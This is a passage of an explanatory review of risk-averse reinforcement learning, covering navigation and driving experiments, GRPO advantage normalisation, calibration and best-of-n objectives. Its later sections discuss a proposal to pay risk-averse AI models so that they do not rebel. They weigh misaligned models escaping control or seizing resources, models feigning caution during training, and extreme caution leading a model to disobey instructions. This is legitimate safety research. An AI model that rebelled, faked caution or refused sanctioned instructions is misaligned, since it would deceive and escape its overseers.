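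Of the experiments described here, this one gives the clearest support for risk aversion under distribution shift, because both policies came from the same map and the researchers changed it deliberately. But their theorem does not explain the result, because on the original map the vehicle had no chance of hitting an obstacle in a free square. More likely, the CVaR vehicle kept its distance from obstacles in case a random move pushed it into one, and this also protected it when an obstacle had moved by one square. That distance would not have helped if a new obstacle had appeared in the open.

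Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tested a change that this kind of margin could not protect against. Their agent had to pass through a gap in a field of lava while wind sometimes turned the agent. They computed its return distributions for a light south wind that turned it 25% of the time. They then let it choose actions by CVaR, at various levels, in other winds. The table shows how often it fell into the lava.

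| Wind in the test | Best CVaR level | Average of all levels | Worst CVaR level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light south, as in training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strong south | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Light north | 22% | 27% | 33% |
| Light east | 34% | 44% | 49% |

The best level was 50% in the strong south wind, 10% in the north wind and 90% in the east wind. Schubert and colleagues conclude that no fixed level suits every environment. But they tested each level in only 100 episodes, and ten equally good policies would often differ this much by chance. The more reliable finding is that no level came close to preventing falls once the wind changed direction. The south wind had not turned the agent in those directions, so reweighting its experience could not prepare it for them.

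### Adapting the level of caution

Schubert and colleagues' own method, Automatic Risk Adaptation (ARA), makes the CVaR level depend on how familiar the current state is. A network with fixed random weights converts each state into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers. The second network's error, u, is small for states that come up often in training and usually larger for unfamiliar ones. ARA sets the CVaR level to e^(−u), so the agent is almost risk-neutral when u is close to zero and considers only the worst 10% of outcomes when u is 2.3.

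The paper reports up to seven times fewer failures and up to 14% better generalisation, but both figures come from environments like those used in training. The 14% is the improvement in average return on a four-legged robot whose friction and body mass varied by up to 20% between episodes, in both training and tests. The factor of seven comes from a two-legged robot on varied terrain, which also changed throughout training. All the agents had the same varied training, so the comparison is fair, but it does not test how well they cope with conditions they were not trained on.

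The factor of seven is also relative to agents with a fixed CVaR level. ARA reduced failures by a factor of four compared with the risk-neutral agent, which implies that the fixed-level agents fell more often than the risk-neutral one. On the four-legged robot, the most cautious of the three fixed levels that Schubert and colleagues tried gave the best return, while on a hopping robot the least cautious did best.

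Yoo and Woo report that their method reduced risk by 11.2% to 18.5% in simulated currency trading. The older method they compared it with was also risk-averse, so the result doesn't show whether risk aversion itself helped. When the goal was to maximise the average return over the worst half of outcomes, the new method scored 557 and the older one 454, but the new method's score had a spread of 173 across five training runs. In stock trading, the scores were almost equal, at 31.2 and 30.9. A simulated drone flying in wind reached its goal in 88% of attempts with the new method and 82% with the older one. Yoo and Woo address the usual shift in offline learning, where the agent's actions differ from those in the records.

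### When caution causes collisions

A risk-averse agent can be much less safe than a risk-neutral one. In *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated boat among obstacles and currents that its sensors could not detect. They trained a risk-neutral IQN agent and then had the same network choose actions by different measures. In the hardest setting, it reached its goal in 73.3% of runs when it maximised the mean, 43.3% when it maximised CVaR at the 50% level and 17.3% at the 25% level.

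In the easiest setting, the cautious boat, acting at the 25% level, hit something or left the permitted area in 68% of runs. It succeeded in 30.7% and ran out of time in only 1.3%, so slowness explains few of its failures. Zhang and colleagues attribute its poor performance to the information it discards when it ignores three quarters of its quantiles. Another likely cause is that the network had learned return distributions for a boat that would continue to act risk-neutrally.

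A much milder form of pessimism worked better. Zhang and colleagues also trained an agent on many different weightings of the quantiles. In the tests, it valued each action under the worst weighting within a small Kullback–Leibler divergence of equal weights. The worst weights have the same exponential form as those behind entropic risk. This agent succeeded in 86.7% of runs in the hardest setting, compared with 82.7% when the same network maximised the mean, a difference of six runs over 150 layouts. The limit on the weights was so tight that the worst weighting would raise the delivery robot's 5% crash probability only to about 7%, whereas CVaR at the 25% level would raise it to 20%.

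### Driving in denser traffic

In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to cross a junction with no traffic lights. They tested the cars in ordinary traffic of about 20 vehicles per kilometre and on left turns through denser traffic of about 30 vehicles per kilometre. The table shows how many trips ended in a collision or a serious traffic violation, averaged over three training runs.

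| Agent | Ordinary traffic | Denser traffic |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.1% | 35.3% |
| Distributional SAC | 14.6% | 21.6% |
| SAC with an ensemble | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Distributional ensemble, CVaR at 25% | 10.1% | 15.5% |
| Distributional ensemble, CVaR at 25%, safety filter | 4.5% | 7.9% |

The agent that maximised CVaR had about half as many violations in dense traffic as the ordinary ensemble. However, it also learned whole return distributions, which may have helped by itself, since distributional SAC without an ensemble did much better than plain SAC. To isolate the effect of risk aversion, Li and colleagues would have needed to compare the agent with an ensemble of distributional critics that maximised the mean.

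Most of the advantage was also present before the traffic changed. Moving to dense traffic increased violations by 53% for the CVaR agent without a filter, 48% for distributional SAC and 67% for plain SAC. The CVaR agent drove more safely than the others in both conditions, but it was not much less affected by the denser traffic. Results varied widely between runs, especially for plain SAC, whose violation rate in dense traffic had a standard deviation of almost 16 percentage points.

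### A fairer comparison

None of these experiments included the most important alternative to risk aversion, a risk-neutral agent that has a memory and was trained in more varied environments. Schubert and colleagues varied the training of all their agents, so they could not measure the effect of that variety. Zhang and colleagues changed the obstacle layout between episodes, but in the main comparison they changed only how a trained network chose its actions.

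An experiment could separate the effect of risk aversion from the effect of training in many environments by comparing four groups of agents with the same network and the same amount of experience. One risk-neutral group and one risk-averse group would train in a single environment, and another of each would train in many. A fifth group could train for the worst case over a set of environments, to represent the robust approach. The researchers would need to report accidents separately from return.

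A test could start with the lava world in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a collection of small test environments that DeepMind researchers published in 2017. The agent trains on one arrangement of lava and then has to cross another. The test would need some random moves, because if every move is deterministic, the return of a fixed policy does not vary, and maximizing CVaR leads to the same path as maximizing the mean.

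The test should include three changes:

- Random moves become more common, but by less than a factor of 1/τ.
- Random moves become more common by a much larger factor.
- A new danger appears that was not in the training maps at all.

The theory gives risk-averse agents a guarantee only for the first change. If varied training protected risk-neutral agents against that change as well as risk aversion does, and protected them better against the other two, designers would gain more from working on the simulator than on the objective. Risk aversion would be worth adding if it still reduced accidents among agents that had all had varied training.

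### A wider spread as a warning

An agent that could tell when its environment had changed wouldn't need to be cautious all the time. Stan's (2025) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Detecting Environment Changes via Quantile Spread in Quantile Regression Deep-Q Networks*, tests whether the spread of a learned return distribution can reveal such a change. Stan trained one QR-DQN agent to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a moving cart, then gave it poles of other lengths. Stan measured the spread as the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predicted return, averaged over the second half of each episode.

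| Pole length | Predicted spread |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 0.5, as in training | 0.19 |
| 0.55 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2.18 |
| 2 | 2.64 |
| 3 | 2.19 |
| 10 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 1.03 |

Stan counted an increase of more than 0.01 in the spread as a sign of change. This rule flagged every large change and neither of the two small ones, which did not affect the agent's performance. But the spread does not measure how large a change is, since it was smaller for a pole forty times the original length than for one four times the original length. The rule also flagged the shortest pole, which the agent balanced without difficulty. With only one trained agent, the test can't show how often the rule would give false alarms in other training runs.

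The alarm worked in this game because each push on the cart has a predictable result. A perfectly trained network would therefore predict almost no spread, so the spread Stan measured was mostly the network's own error, which grew when the pole reached unfamiliar positions. In an environment with randomness, the ordinary spread in outcomes could hide this signal. Stan leaves that problem for future work.

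Like an ensemble, the network cannot react to a change that the delivery robot's sensors do not detect. Even if the network learned about the extra crashes in winter, it would not trigger this alarm, because with a crash probability of 20%, the 25th and 75th percentiles are both still 10.

### Handing over control

Once an alarm goes off, the agent needs something safer to do. Li's *RSCA* combines a fast policy with a slower planner that uses an ensemble of learned models of the environment. When the models disagree, the planner becomes more likely to choose the next action. To keep the agent from switching back and forth between the two, the system can also smooth this probability over time, taking 90% of it from the previous step and 10% from the current disagreement.

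In noisy environments, the memory reduced this switching by 96%, but it also delayed the planner when a real change occurred. Li tested versions with and without the memory on a pole-balancing task in which gravity rose from 9.8 to 15 metres per second squared. At the highest gravity, the version with memory failed in 20% of episodes, while the other never failed. Elsewhere in the paper, Li puts the additional failures at about 3%, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The test also favoured handing control to the planner, because Li chose a range of gravity in which the fast policy would eventually fail but the planner could still succeed.

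In the driving experiments by Li and colleagues, the results depended heavily on when the backup took over. One of their comparison methods, Recovery RL, switched to a recovery policy whenever the estimated danger passed a threshold, and the car got stuck on 47% of trips in dense traffic. A fixed safety filter left the car stuck on 84% to 88% of trips. Li and colleagues' own filter became stricter gradually as the estimated uncertainty rose, and the car got stuck on 4% to 6% of trips and committed violations on 8% to 9%. The filter's uncertainty estimate combined the critics' disagreement about the worst outcomes with the spread they predicted within those outcomes.

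In one demonstration, three crashed cars blocked the junction, which rarely happened in training. The uncertainty estimate rose sharply, and the filter made the car brake and creep around the wreckage. This is a single case, but a gradual response suits this kind of change because a car that slows down has more time to see what is ahead. The delivery robot has no equally dependable fallback, since switching to the long route is the right response to ice on the short one but not to a flood.

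## Whether language-model agents should be trained to avoid risk

Language models can also act, for example by running code, sending messages or spending money, and companies train them with reinforcement learning too. The model answers a prompt and receives a reward for its answer. The reward may come from a preference model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, or from an automatic checker that compares a result with the known solution or runs a program against tests. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) write the usual objective as the mean reward over prompts and answers, so this training is risk-neutral by default.

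### Dividing by the spread of rewards

One popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), may look as if it penalises variance. The model answers each prompt several times, and GRPO converts the rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two of eight answers are right. The mean is 0.25, so subtracting it gives right answers an advantage of +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.43, changes these to +1.73 and −0.58. This scales every advantage by the same factor, so the model still learns to prefer the right answers.

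Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards changes how much each prompt counts. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update is proportional to that standard deviation with the division and to the variance without it.

| Right answers out of 8 | Update with division | Update without division |
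|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The division therefore gives more weight to prompts that the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right. On a set of 215,608 maths problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that it raises these prompts' share of the learning signal from 14% to 25%.

In large groups, GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of p, where p is the probability of a right answer. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) likewise finds that GRPO optimises an increasing function of p. On any single prompt, the best policy is therefore still the one most likely to be right. Across prompts, a cautious objective would give extra weight to those on which the model does worst. The arcsine increases almost twice as much when p rises from 5% to 10% as when it rises from 50%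 to 55%, but it increases as much from 90% to 95% as from 5% to 10%.

If the reward for the same answer varies by chance, dividing by the group's standard deviation can even favour the riskier choice. Suppose a language model plans trips for the delivery robot, and a crash now scores −200, so the short route averages −0.5 and the long one still averages 6. A group contains four trips by each route. In 81% of such groups no trip crashes, and each short trip gets an advantage of +1 and each long one −1. When one trip crashes, the standard deviation rises to 69, and the crash gets an advantage of only −2.6. In a group of eight, no advantage can be lower than −√7, or about −2.65, however bad the outcome.

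The advantages of the four short trips sum to +4 in a group without a crash and −1.4 in a group with one, so training pushes the model towards the short route. Without the division, the sums would be +8 and −97, and training would push the model towards the long route.

### Rewards for stating calibrated confidence

The same distortion occurs when researchers train models to state probabilities. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) rewarded a model with the logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the actual outcome. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% earns the highest average reward, so a learner that maximises the average should learn to forecast 70%.

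They tried this on synthetic questions with known probabilities and on real gene experiments, where Qwen3-4B, a small language model, predicted whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events occurred.

| Training method | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
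|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

On the synthetic questions, GRPO drove every forecast to 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest probabilities available. Once most of a group's forecasts are above 50%, their rewards differ more when the event does not happen than when it does. Because GRPO divides by the spread of these rewards, it then shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than it shrinks the reward for being right.

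Without the division, a risk-neutral learner produced an explicit and fairly accurate estimate of its own uncertainty. The objective had to reward accurate forecasts but did not have to be averse to risk. Accuracy at a threshold of 50% was nearly the same under every method, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the overconfidence. The experiment does not test whether a model acts sensibly on its forecasts, and a model that correctly forecasts a 5% chance that a command will delete a customer's files can still run it.

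### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Other training methods score a model by the best of several attempts. This suits problems where a checker can pick out a correct proof and discard the failures. If the reward for each answer is fixed, the best policy for a single prompt does not change, because a higher chance of success per attempt also means a higher chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If rewards are uncertain, the objective is risk-seeking, because a bad outcome doesn't count when another attempt does better. If a crash scores −200, the better of two independent trips by the short route scores 10 unless both crash, for an average of about 9.5. The better of two long trips scores 6.

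Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues use this effect on purpose in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (2026). In one of their examples, an agent chooses between an option that is always worth 2 and a gamble that is worth 10 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing, which gives it a mean of 1. If the agent gets two tries, the best policy picks the gamble on about 31% of tries. An agent that maximises the mean would never pick it. The two-try agent would not pick it either if the gamble's highest value were 2 or less.

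In longer tasks, the agent takes the maximum over estimates of the expected return, which average out randomness in the environment. It therefore seeks out actions whose value it is unsure about, so it explores without a separate exploration bonus. On the MinAtar games, it beat a version of PPO with such a bonus. It did best with a setting equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 tries, so only a mild preference for uncertainty helped.

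GX-Chen and colleagues apply the idea to uncertainty about what the user wants. Suppose someone asks for a report on Georgia and is equally likely to mean the country or the US state. A report on the right one scores 1, a report on the wrong one scores 0, and a report that briefly covers both scores 0.6. Training on the mean reward teaches the model to always cover both. If the model is instead scored on the better of two attempts, the best policy is to write about the country 40% of the time, the state 40% of the time and both 20% of the time.

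That raises the score from 0.6 to 0.76 for a user who sees both attempts and picks one, but a user who sees only one attempt gets 0.52 on average. SAC and TD3 handle uncertainty in the opposite way, by taking the lower of two critics' estimates. Which approach is better depends on whether someone can discard the failures. A failed proof wastes some computing time, but an agent that has sent two emails can't withdraw the worse one.

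### Caution from fine-tuning

Risk-averse fine-tuning instead concentrates on the cases where a model does worst. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models to respond well to difficult prompts and measured the average reward on the least favourable ones. Its method scored higher on those prompts than all the baselines, including ordinary training on human feedback, and the researchers extended the experiments to a model with 6 billion parameters. Because the test measured risk across prompts, the result shows that the model answers difficult requests more reliably, but not that it avoids actions with a small chance of disaster.

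Ordinary safety training may already produce some caution. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models and found that tuning them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10% higher ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% lower appetite for risk. They warn that such tuning can also make models avoid risks worth taking.

However, not all of the newest models lean towards caution. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15, and looked for the sure amount that each model valued as highly as the gamble. Among OpenAI's full-size models, GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which is exactly risk-neutral on their scale. Many recent models seem to compute the expected value and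 choose by it, whatever the prize is. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse and more sensitive to context, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose.

Most of these were hypothetical gambles with even odds. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that we can learn little from them about very unlikely disasters, and that an agent's answers to lottery questions may not predict what it does when it can break a rule to finish a task.

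### Paying a cautious model not to rebel

The most ambitious case for risk-averse language models is Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill. It concerns a future model that turns out misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a model might try to escape human control, and it has little to lose by trying if it expects its developers to modify it or shut it down anyway. *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes paying the model for its work and letting it spend the money, within limits, on whatever it values, so that it has something to lose.

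For a model that values resources in a risk-neutral way, this would be hopelessly expensive. If it thought it had a 50% chance of seizing the universe's resources, the offer would have to exceed half of them. The authors therefore want developers to train models so that each additional dollar is worth less than the last. Their example is the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the model's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments. Utility is 0 at no wealth and 0.63 at $100, and it approaches 1 but never exceeds it. A successful rebellion is therefore worth at most 1 and a failed one 0, so a 50% chance of success is worth 0.5. If the model thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will really pay the promised sum x, cooperation is worth

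0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x))

This exceeds 0.5 when x is about $394. With future payments discounted at 10% a year, that is a wage of about 10 cents a day. The same calculation gives the smallest sufficient offer for other beliefs:

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance of being paid | Smallest sufficient offer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | $82 |
| 50% | 60% | $180 |
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 80% | 90% | $220 |
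| 50% | 50% | None |

An offer of any size will fail unless the model assigns a higher probability to being paid than to rebelling successfully. Forethought concedes that the plan can't restrain a model that is almost certain to win. The plan is meant for earlier and weaker models, which could reveal their misalignment or do safety research in exchange for pay.

More risk aversion is not always safer. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 in its utility function, a model that could steal $10 with a 99% chance of success would still prefer the 51% chance of $394, but it would steal the $10 if the coefficient were 0.1. Less risk aversion makes deals more expensive but not impossible. With a coefficient 10,000 times smaller than 0.01, the model would be nearly risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000, and the offer would have to be about $3.94 million.

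### Why this is still expected utility

The proposal uses the exponential utility function that underlies entropic risk. A model that maximised the average of this function would satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so the proposal fits the view that the right reward makes risk estimates unnecessary. The model would not need to estimate variance, but it would still need to judge how likely rebellion is to succeed and how likely humans are to pay.

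One reason for choosing this function is that the model's preferences between gambles would not depend on how rich it already is. The model would not grow bolder as its savings grew, and trainers could tell which gamble it should prefer without knowing what it owned. The function also blocks an argument that might lead a clever model to abandon its caution. With many kinds of risk aversion, someone who turns down one favourable bet would accept a thousand independent copies of it, because the gains and losses largely cancel out. If an agent with exponential utility rejects each of the independent bets, it also rejects the whole set, so a thousand copies of the model would have no reason to agree to gamble together.

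Many people would find it absurd to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. Forethought agrees that this preference seems unwise, but says it contains no inconsistency that would push a reflective model to give it up.

### Whether such a model would be useful

A model that avoided every risk would be a poor investor or researcher. Forethought responds that the model would be risk-averse with its own resources but not with its employer's. Similarly, hedge-fund traders are usually cautious with their own money, but funds design their bonuses to make them take more risk with the fund's.

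The exponential utility makes such a bonus easy to calculate. Suppose a task gives a score between 0 and 1. The developer pays the model nothing for a score of 0, $28.77 for 0.5 and $69.31 for 1, and these payments have utilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. An even chance of scoring 1 or 0 then has the same expected utility as a certain score of 0.5, so the model is risk-neutral about the score although it is risk-averse about dollars. Forethought proposes payments of this kind during reinforcement learning, so that the same training could make a model both capable and cautious.

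The argument shows that an agent can be both cautious and useful if it has roughly this utility and trusts the payments. It is not evidence that a trained model would keep its caution from affecting its usefulness. Payment also encourages good work only to the extent that developers can recognise it. Alignment research is hard to judge, so Forethought suggests deferring payments for it and auditing samples in detail.

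Extreme caution about losses is a harder problem. Under the example utility, losing $2,000 from a starting point of zero has a utility of about −485 million, while no gain has a utility above 1, so the model would refuse any gamble with more than about a one in 485 million chance of that loss. If it cared about human welfare in the same way, it might disobey any instruction that slightly raised the risk of a catastrophe. Forethought replies that payment would let the model reduce the harm from a catastrophe, which it would value almost as much as preventing one. But if an instruction multiplied a very small risk by 1,000, the model would obey only if it was more than 99.9% sure of receiving and spending its pay even in the catastrophe. Forethought therefore advises against combining this utility with an unrestricted goal of maximising welfare.

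### From small stakes to large ones

Developers can offer a model real gambles over a few dollars but not over control of the world, so risk aversion learned from small gambles has to carry over to large ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley, ran the first experiments on this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then gave it hypothetical choices with stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The table shows how often it chose the safe option, called "Cooperate", at the highest stakes.

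| Training on small stakes | Chose "Cooperate" |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Activation steering (adding a fixed signal to the network's internal activity) | 39% |
| Direct preference optimisation (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (imitating worked answers) | 70% |
| The same, with some questions whose options are equally good | 70% |

The effect also appeared in four other models from three families. Zhang and colleagues conclude that risk aversion can carry over, but not yet consistently enough to serve as a failsafe. A model that cooperated 70% of the time would cooperate ten times in a row about 3% of the time if its choices were independent.

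Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach caution as part of a model's character. They gave one copy of a model a short first-person description, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained a second copy to answer open-ended questions as the first did, without seeing the description. The main test used menus of options with numerical probabilities, but the second copy's training included none. They did this with two Qwen and two Gemma models of 9 to 31 billion parameters, using twelve versions of the description for each.

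With the best version of character training, the two Qwen models chose correctly in 90% and 95% of cases when the researchers changed the format of the questions, for example by hiding the decision inside a larger task. Qwen models trained directly on the benchmark chose correctly in 46% to 57% of cases. On the Gemma models, benchmark training did as well or better. Picking the best of twelve versions makes character training look somewhat better than it is. Plain statements of identity worked better than rules of the form "whenever this happens, I do that", and adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

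Dhoot and colleagues found that the largest Gemma model was too cautious every time they tested it with gambles close to the point of indifference. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, an unintended effect. Their scores on a standard test of general knowledge changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

In the Gemma models, caution with money transferred strongly to computing time, but more weakly to lives saved and to another user's money. The weak transfer to a user's money suits Forethought's purposes, because the model is supposed to be risk-averse only with its own resources.

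Both experiments asked models what they would choose, without giving them anything to gain from the choice. A misaligned model might give cautious answers in training because it expects developers to reward them. Forethought hopes that developers could train risk aversion into a model before it is capable of this strategy, because the trait is simple and easy to reward correctly. It also points out that every alignment method has to carry over from training to situations that are too dangerous to rehearse. That is a reason not to single out this proposal for criticism, but it isn't evidence that the transfer will work. Caution might also spread to situations where it is unwanted, and a misaligned model might refuse the offered deals because accepting one would expose it.

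### Whose attitude to risk

An agent that books tables or invests savings takes risks on someone else's behalf. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) asks whose attitude to risk should guide such an agent. In one example, Nate and Kate both like a new restaurant more than twice as much as an old one, but the new one takes no reservations and each has a 50% chance of getting in. Nate is happy to take the chance, while Kate would rather have a guaranteed table at the old restaurant. An agent that maximised each person's expected rating would send both to the new one, and Kate would have reason to complain even if she got a table.

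Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to design the agent. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk, as a personal assistant might. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets or tightly limits that attitude, much as professional standards limit what a lawyer may do for a client. A proxy suits Kate's dinner, where only she bears the loss. It suits a reckless investor less well, and it is a poor choice where the agent's failures would hurt people who never agreed to the risk.

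A proxy also has to learn its user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that people's answers about hypothetical gambles do not predict their real choices well, so fine-tuning on those answers could copy the wrong attitude. They suggest sorting users into a few broad risk classes as a starting point. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues found that models matched the risk attitude of a described person reasonably well in simple situations and less well in complex ones.

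Forethought's proposal concerns what the agent wants for itself, so it doesn't settle this question. An agent could be extremely cautious about its own pay and still take risks on a user's behalf, such as queuing for them outside a new restaurant.
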